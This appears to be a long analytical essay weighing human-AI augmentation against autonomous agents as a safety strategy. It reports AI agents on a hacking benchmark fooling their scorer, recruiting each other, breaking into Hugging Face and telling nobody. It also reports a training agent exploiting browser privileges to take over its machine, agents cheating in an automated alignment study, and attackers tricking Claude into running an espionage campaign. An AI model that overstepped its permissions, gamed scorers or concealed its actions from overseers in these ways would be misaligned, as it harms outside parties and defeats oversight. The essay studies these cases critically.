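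Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but could give the others useful information.

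The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. An agent found working login credentials on the public internet, then discovered a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private files. About 700 agents joined in. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
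|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other notes on a shared server and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26 to July 4 | Agents gained administrator access to the server and eventually overloaded it | On June 27, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | The first new agents started on July 7 | OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing |
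| July 8 to 9 | New agents set up another message board and worked out the flags | OpenAI did not intervene |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents found credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 |
| July 19 to 20 | | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it with the break-in |

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, but recognising this seldom stopped the agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR found one that refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another that avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*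 (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. On both accounts, OpenAI had asked the agents to break in through a specified flaw, and they instead pursued a passing score, which is a petty goal, but one of their own in the sense the argument requires.

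They probably acquired it in training. OpenAI describes an earlier agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take over the machine, and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. This kind of forbidden probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack.

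### How much the incident proves

OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that running its agents with the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

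These are good reasons to expect less of this behaviour in ordinary use. But ordinary work includes many impossible tasks, such as a report that depends on a deleted file. The first attempt on the shared server, in May, began with a spreadsheet task whose links the agent couldn't open. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when there are so many agents. It would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, though seven agents would have had far less help from one another.

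Other cases suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period, its agreement with METR limited the work to seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model and relied heavily on another, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although it had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,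 reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent. These limits matter more for questions about motives and about how common the behaviour is than for the basic facts, which OpenAI confirmed despite having every reason to play them down.

The incident shows that agents pursuing their own goals can do real damage, but not that this is the gravest danger from AI. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which is a judgment about what more capable agents might do later. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and METR did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

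Aguirre lists several other dangers, including the concentration of power, weapons that more people can build, and war between states that fear falling behind. He thinks many of them would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. A reader of the cyborgism proposal made the related objection that humanity doesn't control climate change, pandemics or nuclear weapons either, because its power grows faster than its ability to act coherently. The safety argument still works if autonomous agents aren't the gravest danger, as long as removing the danger they pose would make a substantial difference.

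### What follows for human-AI teams

In the ExploitGym test, people stated a goal and waited for the result, as the researcher does when she hands over her whole review of school start times. Nobody ran the same models in a human-AI team, with a person choosing each step, so we can't infer from the incident how much safer that would have been.

The attack shows how much agents can do between human choices. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute, day and night. One person would need about 580 hours to read them all at half a minute each. If a person had needed to choose every action, the attack could not have happened at that speed, and someone would have had to decide to break into another company.

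OpenAI's staff supervised the agents from outside, which is a much weaker arrangement. They saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and testing continued or resumed each time. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of those signs could have prompted an earlier response. The arrangement failed the stopping test because staff could stop the agents but did not understand what the agents were doing.

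### Whether a useful AI can avoid being an agent

A base model in Loom writes eight paragraphs and stops, so the second premise is nearly true of it by definition. But people want their tools to improve, and many improvements make a tool more like an agent.

Kees and janus illustrate this with a missile. A better shape or a launcher with finer angle adjustment makes the missile more useful without making it goal-directed. But the engineer can't predict every gust of wind or vibration, so past a certain point only an onboard computer can make it more accurate. The missile then selects actions to bring about an outcome, and each improvement to the computer makes it more of an agent.

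A research tool can develop in the same way. At first it suggests search terms. Then it runs the searches itself, to save the researcher from typing them in, and skips results that look irrelevant. Later it follows up references on its own and emails authors for missing data. Each change saves her time, and none seems important to her. Kees and janus warned that requiring her approval wouldn't change the nature of such a system. A developer who makes a tool good at doing what an agent would do has probably built an agent.

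A "genie" is an AI that carries out one order and then waits for the next. It needs almost all the abilities of an agent that keeps acting without new orders. A developer can remove the wait with a few lines of code, so a tool that is safe when sold can still bring autonomous agents closer.

The stricter of two possible answers is to accept only improvements like the missile's shape. A more accurate encyclopedia helps its readers without becoming an agent, and so does an interface that shows a researcher the probability the model assigned to each word. This answer keeps the second premise true but rules out most products that companies now sell.

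Aguirre takes the more permissive approach. A tool may be very capable, and may even act autonomously within a narrow field, as long as it doesn't combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, and people's control over it matches its capability. A self-steering missile would count as narrow. This line is easier to reconcile with useful products, but it gives up the claim that the AI isn't an agent. Somebody then has to decide how much generality and autonomy together are too much. The July attack shows why this is hard. The models were taking a narrow test, but their general abilities let them write a message, recruit other agents and look for passwords.

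Kees and janus accepted that a person and a model together function as an agent. The other objection, raised by some of their readers, is that this agent's goals might belong to neither the person nor the model. A possible example is the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who confronted supposed conspirators after an AI had confirmed their suspicions. Such a user may have wanted only reassurance at first, and the model had no plan for a confrontation, so the aim developed during the conversation.

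Proponents can reply that a human-AI pair still can't act without the person. It moves at her speed, and a friend can talk to her or take her to a doctor. One reader of the cyborgism proposal thought aligning such a pair was in many ways easier than aligning an AI, though in some ways harder because of human psychology. The reply is convincing for a single pair but less so when millions of people use the same model, because slightly influencing each of them in the same direction could change an election, even if the model only writes text.

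The second premise therefore holds for direct action, at least for simple tools, but it doesn't cover influence. An AI that supplies only text can still do harm through what its user does with the text, so safety depends on the user's choices.

### What the person's choices have to catch

The argument requires only that the person refuse the steps that would do serious harm, not that she be right about everything. How much this protects her depends heavily on how often she refuses them.

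Suppose a job has 100 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful. If nobody checks, the chance that at least one harmful step takes effect is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If she refuses a share r of the harmful steps, it is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰:

| Share of harmful steps refused | Chance that at least one takes effect |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 13.6%, the rate in the Claude Code trial | 8.3% |
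| 90% | 1.0% |

At the rate in the trial, having a person approve each step is barely safer than letting the agent run. The calculation is too optimistic for a misaligned model, which might propose harmful steps when its user is least likely to notice. Bias is also harder to spot than a dangerous command, and most people in the experiments with biased writing assistants never noticed it.

The premise is more plausible when the person does more than approve the AI's work. A researcher who reads the studies and writes the conclusion herself can catch an error that she would have missed if the AI had given her a finished review. The argument depends heavily on this difference, because only augmentation that leaves this work to her provides a reliable check.

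### People with harmful aims

Careful checking by a person gives no protection if that person wants something harmful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude to spy on organisations around the world. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025.

*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to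 a Chinese state-sponsored group. These are mostly Anthropic's own findings, and outsiders have little way to check the attribution or the percentages.

This case did not require a misaligned AI, because the harm came from the goal people set. Proponents of augmentation could object, largely correctly, that an operation in which the machine does 80% to 90% of the work is closer to automation. But this defends only part of their argument, because hackers who made every choice themselves would still have wanted the same secrets, and an AI that explained flaws and drafted code would still have helped them.

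The group would mainly have been short of labour. If an AI does 80% to 90% of a job that used to take ten people, one or two people can do it. With a tool that waits for a human choice at each step, the group would need more people or more time. Augmentation in the strict sense therefore limits the scale of misuse without preventing it. OpenAI expects the problem to grow, and warns in its report on the July incident that attackers will deliberately use groups of cooperating agents.

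Some forms of augmentation may even make misuse easier. The attackers had to deceive Claude because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such requests. Cyborgism uses base models to avoid giving goals to machines, but base models have no such training, and no provider monitors a user who has downloaded one.

Kees and janus were more worried about another group of users, the researchers who make AI more capable. A tool that helps people think about alignment probably also helps people build autonomous agents, and Kees and janus considered this the weakest part of their plan. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access to the tools if necessary, but recognised that a tool that is easy to use and works well is hard to keep within a small community.

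### Concentrated power and unfamiliar conditions

Power can become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Aguirre expects very capable autonomous AI to absorb a large part of economic and social life into systems that a few giant companies run. Those companies might take over governments or be taken over by them.

One advantage of augmentation is that a company or ruler who still needs millions of people to do the work has to keep them reasonably willing, since they can strike or resign. But this protection weakens as each person gets more done. If one company's staff had far better tools than everyone else, the company could gain a dominant position even with humans making every decision. Aguirre himself argues that societies would need new ways to develop AI and share its benefits, even if they built only tools.

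Another objection, made by the computer scientist Wei Dai, is that even well-meaning people's values may fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as AI systems do. A program trained on daylight photographs may recognise animals perfectly in daylight but give nearly random answers about pictures taken at night. People learned their values in a world that changed slowly and where an individual could affect relatively few others. If someone suddenly had the power to redesign a whole society or change her own desires, her moral intuitions might give her no guidance, or bad guidance that felt right. An AI that did exactly what she asked could put her in that position before her thinking could adapt.

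Readers of the cyborgism proposal raised a cruder version, that people with unlimited power tend to go mad. One of them added that designing guardrails for such people would repeat the alignment problem with the extra difficulty of a human brain. This seems too strong, since ordinary users of augmentation are far from having unlimited power. But it points to a tension in the proposal, because the more augmentation achieves, the less we can infer about its safety from our experience with unaugmented people.

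### What people have that AI agents lack

Proponents can answer that people are dangerous in ways that societies have learned to handle. They can point to four advantages.

The first reason is that human motives are familiar. A bank knows that an employee might steal, and roughly what would tempt her. The motive for the July attack was much harder to establish. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing over six days and still describe parts of their analysis of motives as uncertain.

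Courts can also fine people or send them to prison, and most people fear this enough to take it into account. The agents in July seem to have had little comparable fear. When one was asked to accept "permadeath" for an experiment that would help the others, it decided to go ahead. Law has limits, though. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the hackers who used Claude worked for a state that had no wish to punish them. Anthropic, which supplied the AI, stopped them.

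Large human plans usually depend on many people, any of whom may refuse to help or may report the plan. If 700 people took part in an attack and each independently had a 1% chance of warning the authorities, the chance that nobody would warn them is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Real people don't act independently, and armies and companies have kept terrible secrets. But 700 copies of two models are probably much more alike than 700 people, and none of them reported the attack to OpenAI. Augmentation preserves this check only while plans still need many participants, because if one person with an AI can replace ten, nine fewer people might object.

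The last advantage is that people are slow. A person who reads and chooses can do only so much in a day, which gives others time to notice problems and her time to reconsider. Slowness is also the best available answer to Wei Dai's objection, because if power grows slowly enough, people can discover where their values give bad results and correct one another. But competitors have an incentive to remove that slowness.

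These advantages make bad human aims easier to detect and contain, but they don't make human aims acceptable in general. Malicious people can also direct autonomous agents, and an agent that faithfully obeys its owner gives a criminal more power than a tool that needs her input at every step. Human unreliability favours autonomous AI only if the AI has better aims than the people who would otherwise decide, and if people can tell that it does. After July, few developers could be confident that either condition held.

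### How capable the teams must be

The premise about capability can mean that human-AI teams outperform humans working alone, or that they perform well enough for companies and governments to give up autonomous agents. Most experiments support the first claim, which is enough for a hospital that wants to help its doctors. But augmentation can replace autonomous agents only if the second is true, and on average teams have done worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

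Aguirre is confident that tools can deliver most of the benefits people want from AI, including advances in medicine, science and education. He may be right, but he is describing what tools could achieve. Kees and janus were more cautious about their own method, acknowledging that much of the evidence for it was anecdotal and that it might make no real difference.

A human-AI team's capability has little effect on whether that team is safe, but it determines how much of the world benefits from that safety. A researcher who refuses to use autonomous agents does nothing to protect Hugging Face if OpenAI keeps testing them. The argument therefore holds even for weak teams if it is only meant for people who want to use AI more safely. Avoiding autonomous AI altogether would require very capable teams, or rules that keep autonomous AI off the market.

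### Which conclusion the premises support

Keeping humans as the agents could reduce one danger without making the whole safe. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody can measure the real ones. Suppose that with autonomous agents there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals and, independently, a 5% chance of one from people misusing AI. The total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If augmentation cuts the first risk to 2% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 6.9%. This is a large improvement, but more than two thirds of the remaining risk comes from misuse. If augmentation also raised the risk of misuse to about 13%, its advantage would disappear.

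The argument holds only in a modest form. Augmentation removes most of the danger from AI systems that act on their own goals, provided that the tools don't gradually become agents and that their users make real choices. It is also safer overall than autonomous AI if it doesn't increase misuse too much. It seems unlikely to, because it leaves people slower and more dependent on one another than autonomous AI would. The stronger claim that augmentation makes people and AI together safe fails because it requires people's aims to be acceptable, and the hackers who used Claude show that some people's aims are not.

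## AI help for alignment researchers who keep the judgment

Augmentation strengthens whoever uses it, so its proponents care who gets it first, and Kees and janus chose alignment researchers. The general proposal is for AI to speed up these researchers' reading, coding and experiments while people decide which problems matter, what counts as evidence and when to accept a result.

OpenAI's plans go further. In 2023, after the 2022 plan that Kees and janus opposed, the company set a goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on vast amounts of computing power. In October 2025, it announced that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal covers AI research in general, including work that makes models more capable.

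*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plan to automate alignment research could unfold. Each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. Early on, people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents propose the directions and assemble most of the safety case themselves, and people act more like a funding body that reads its grantees' reports. Human-led research would stay at the early stage, even if the agents became capable of the later work.

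### Which steps a person can check

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard because people's judgment is systematically flawed, as when many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether.

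A single research project contains all of these. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to stop flattering its users also makes it more honest about its mistakes.

| Step | How easily she can check the AI's work | What she loses if she delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Hard, because it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking | Control over what the project is for |
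| Reading earlier work | Easy for the papers it cites, hard for those it missed | Background that she needs for every later judgment |
| Forming hypotheses | Easy to see whether one makes sense, hard to see which better ones are missing | The chance to think of an explanation that isn't on the list |
| Writing the code | Mostly easy, since she can test it | Little, unless the code contains choices about what to measure |
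| Running the experiments | Easy, since she can read the logs and repeat a run | Little, apart from an early look at odd results |
| Interpreting the results | Hard, because the same numbers can fit several explanations | The connection between what she measured and what she wanted to know |
| Accepting the conclusion | Hardest, because it depends on all the other steps | The last chance to stop an error before others build on it |

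People seem to have the clearest advantage in the first step. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects machines to automate science eventually, but thinks people are still better at finding questions that are important and not merely tractable.

Delegating reading is more likely to cause unnoticed damage than delegating any other step. A summary saves the researcher days, but if she has never read the earlier experiments, she may not realise that her own repeats their main flaw. Engelbart wanted people to gain understanding from their work, and much of that understanding comes from the parts that are easiest to delegate.

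Coding is less safe to delegate than it looks, because it can involve judgment calls that are easy to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the experimenters are looking for. The code would run perfectly, and a reviewer might not check the file name because a human programmer would be unlikely to make that mistake.

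Interpreting results is especially hard in alignment research because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from it about situations they can't test.

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the results incorrectly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model secretly pursues its own aims, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model doesn't. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5¹⁰, a probability of about 0.02%. But if they all rely on one shared assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the probability at 11%. Papers written by copies of one model are particularly likely to share assumptions.

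### When people supply the score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested AI agents on alignment work that a computer can score. It covered ten known failings of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failing, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote down a proposed training method before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

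The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, or standard tests:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, while closing 50% of one and none of the other scores 0. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

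For all ten failings, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model they trained scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is a small example of one model helping to align a stronger one, though the audit covered only the same ten failings.

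For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people got one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150, while people submitted only about four ideas per failing. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had random errors, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1 for the highest of four.

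Another result is more awkward for human-led research. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs did about equally well, and the team suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

But people had already given the agents most of their guidance. They had chosen the ten failings, defined each as a specific behaviour, selected and validated the benchmarks, and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. Those choices mattered, because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The experiment shows that agents can take over forming hypotheses once people have defined success. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

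The agents also sometimes cheated, which shows why somebody has to watch how they get their scores. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. However, the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could be a bigger problem.

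### When the agents have to judge for themselves

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the characters a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

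The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, used hundreds of hours of computing time and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents began with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could help. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

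AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents showed little sign of dishonesty and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their papers failed because the agents misjudged what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach.

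Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably. These biases could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or two, but probably didn't turn good papers into clear rejections. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software, produced much the same failures.

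Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks and how the researchers set them up. The agents searched very effectively when people had fixed the measure of success, but did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. For now, this supports leaving the questions and the standards of evidence to people, though it is weak evidence about later models. Neither study tested human-led research. Nobody compared a researcher who directs agents throughout a project with the same researcher alone or the agents alone, so we don't know whether the team would do better than either.

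### Whether people can recognise good work

Human-led research depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. The alignment researcher Abram Demski is fairly confident that experts can do this, and he wants developers to make language models much more useful to them. He wrote in 2024 that Claude helped him with programming but was nearly useless for his work in mathematical philosophy, where it mostly agreed with him and repeated his points.

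Demski proposed pairing alignment researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. A researcher could highlight a bad passage, choose or write a correction, and preview how the model would behave after learning from it. He wanted these researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because a field whose only plan is to use AI for alignment research has no independent idea of what the AI should do. He was criticizing much older models, but Kirgis and colleagues found that newer ones still struggle with open-ended questions.

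John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more worried about the person using the AI than about the AI itself. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares people who hand this work to AI with a client in a comedy sketch who wants an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't understand why this is impossible, so he can't tell a good expert from one who says yes and delivers something that looks right. Trying again doesn't help, because he never learns that the first attempt failed.

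Wentworth thinks better interfaces could prevent some mistakes, but only if their designers understand alignment well enough to know which mistakes to expect. He mainly advises people to become more expert themselves, and he thinks even partial expertise helps.

Critics reply that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. Most office work depends on this, since managers routinely accept work they couldn't have done. One reader also pointed out that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, research done by humans has the same problem.

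That reply is right about the shared difficulty, but AI can make it worse. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry. They expect these problems even from agents that are not trying to deceive anyone.

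The Kirgis study gives both sides some support. The original authors easily saw that the papers were bad, which fits the view that checking is easier. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they were the kind of expert clients Wentworth recommends. AI reviewers also rejected nearly all the drafts, but both papers were bad, so we don't know whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

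The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for an order in which people could safely hand alignment research over to AI. His paper *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) examines how automation can fail. In a talk the same year, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he was most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments and formal methods, such as proofs. He hopes this research will then help automate the conceptual part. His essay *AI for AI safety* names obstacles including failures of evaluation, AI systems that specifically sabotage safety work, and a shortage of time and political will.

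The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that the first part of this plan is becoming practical. The second part is much less certain. Bowkis and colleagues argue that skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to uncheckable ones, and that nobody can measure whether it does without a way to check those tasks. Researchers can try breaking a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of the pieces will still need judgment, and someone has to combine them.

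People who expect automation to succeed still have a reason to do the research themselves. A commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* considers getting good alignment research from early AI systems about as important as doing it directly, and adds that working hard on alignment may be one of the best ways to learn how to automate it. Wentworth also wants people to keep doing the research themselves, but for different reasons.

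### Tools that help both sides

A tool that helps alignment researchers will usually help capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful. What matters is how much it helps each group. Suppose that alignment needs T_A more years of work at the current pace, dangerous AI needs T_C, and a tool speeds up the two kinds of research by factors s_A and s_C. Alignment is ready first only if

T_A / s_A < T_C / s_C

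The numbers below are invented, with T_A = 20 and T_C = 15.

| Tool | s_A | s_C | Years until alignment is ready | Years until dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Equally useful to both | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Better for capabilities | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Modest but specialised | 1.5 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |

A tool that helps both equally leaves the order unchanged and halves the time governments have to prepare. The specialised tool is the least powerful of the three but the only one that puts alignment first. Nobody can measure these factors reliably, and a tool's designers may be tempted to overestimate how much it favours their own side.

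Automating research in general probably helps capabilities work more than alignment work. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at programming, change the training and measure again, while alignment researchers have to argue about what their measurements mean. Chen and colleagues' method would also work with other benchmarks, and they have published their code. If someone replaced the safety tests with programming tests, the same agents could search for ways to make models more capable. Some alignment results also help capabilities researchers, since a model that invents fewer facts is a better assistant for any researcher.

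Kees and janus considered this dual use the weakest part of their plan. They had hoped that a tool for thinking through concepts might mostly help alignment research, which is wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research, where progress comes largely from trial and error. But they recognised that people who have relied on trial and error could also gain a lot from thinking more clearly.

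Their other safeguard, secrecy, gets harder to maintain as the tools improve. They were prepared to abandon a line of work if the risk grew too great.

Demski proposes starting with models that companies have already released. The public is exposed to the risks of those models anyway, so using them cautiously for alignment need not add much risk. Training them on detailed feedback from alignment researchers would improve them mainly at alignment work. He acknowledged that another of his ideas, connecting models to software that checks proofs, would improve their abilities more broadly. One reader objected that a collaborative AI could multiply everyone's efforts equally, which would be harmful overall because more people work on capabilities than on alignment.

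Companies can also limit what a model will help with. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic restricted the abilities of Claude Fable 5 in frontier AI research. This targets capabilities more directly than keeping a tool secret does, but it also affects people who study the risks. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model in their study and had to seek special access for later experiments. Such access could give alignment researchers an advantage if the company can tell them apart from other AI researchers. That is hard because both groups spend much of their day on the same work, such as writing code and training models.

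## Why human roles shrink as AI gets faster and more capable

Human-led research, like other forms of augmentation, lasts only while people keep making decisions that a machine could make sooner or more cheaply. Even if nobody plans to remove them, people can lose their part in the work because they are slow, because their decisions no longer improve the result, or because they can no longer tell whether the machine's work is good.

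### Speed

Amdahl's law is a formula for the speed-up S of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours. If an AI takes over 80 of those hours of work and does it 20 times faster, its part takes four hours. The person's part still takes 20, so the project takes 24 hours, which is 4.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get the total below 20 hours, so the overall speed-up, S, cannot exceed 5. But if the AI also takes over half of the person's remaining work, the project takes 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 6.9.

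| AI's speed compared with the person's | Speed-up with a human share of 20% | If the AI becomes twice as fast | If the human share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 times | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 4.9 | 9.2 |

While the AI is slow, a company gains more by improving it than by taking work away from people. Once the AI is fast, the reverse is true. Progress in AI therefore gives companies a reason to remove people even if their judgment has not gotten worse.

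Designers of augmentation tools can answer that a better interface would speed up the person's own work. If it let her do her 20 hours of work in 10, the project would take 14 hours, slightly less than if she had handed half of her work over. But she can read and think only so fast, so each further halving is harder to achieve.

Anthropic's use of AI agents shows the pressure to reduce human involvement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) draws on the company's internal data and interviews with 17 employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August 2026 the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees and spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 80% figure is right, an average session would take a fifth as long without the waits. However, *‘An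 army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of delays, not session time, in which case that estimate wouldn't follow.

It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent probably costs little, and its user may be directing several others in the meantime. The figure suggests that people hold up individual sessions, but not that the company would produce five times as much without them.

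AI agents already produce more work than people can supervise thoroughly. Inc. Russia reports from the same study that even a non-technical employee would need half her working time just to read what her agents produce in a day.

### Competence and cost

Speed would matter less if people's decisions were always much better than AI's. The most widely used measure of how far AI has caught up is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months.

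An agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for 12 hours, because the tasks are mostly in software and research engineering, and half the attempts fail. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon for 80% reliability is about a quarter as long, and the horizon for near-perfect reliability is far shorter still. METR is also running out of long tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

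An AI that succeeds in only half its attempts can still save time if its results are easy to check. Suppose a person needs 12 hours to do a task and one hour to check the AI's attempt. If she redoes the failures herself, she spends 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 hours on average. If checking takes eight hours, she spends 14 and would do better to work alone. Time horizons are therefore most informative for tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

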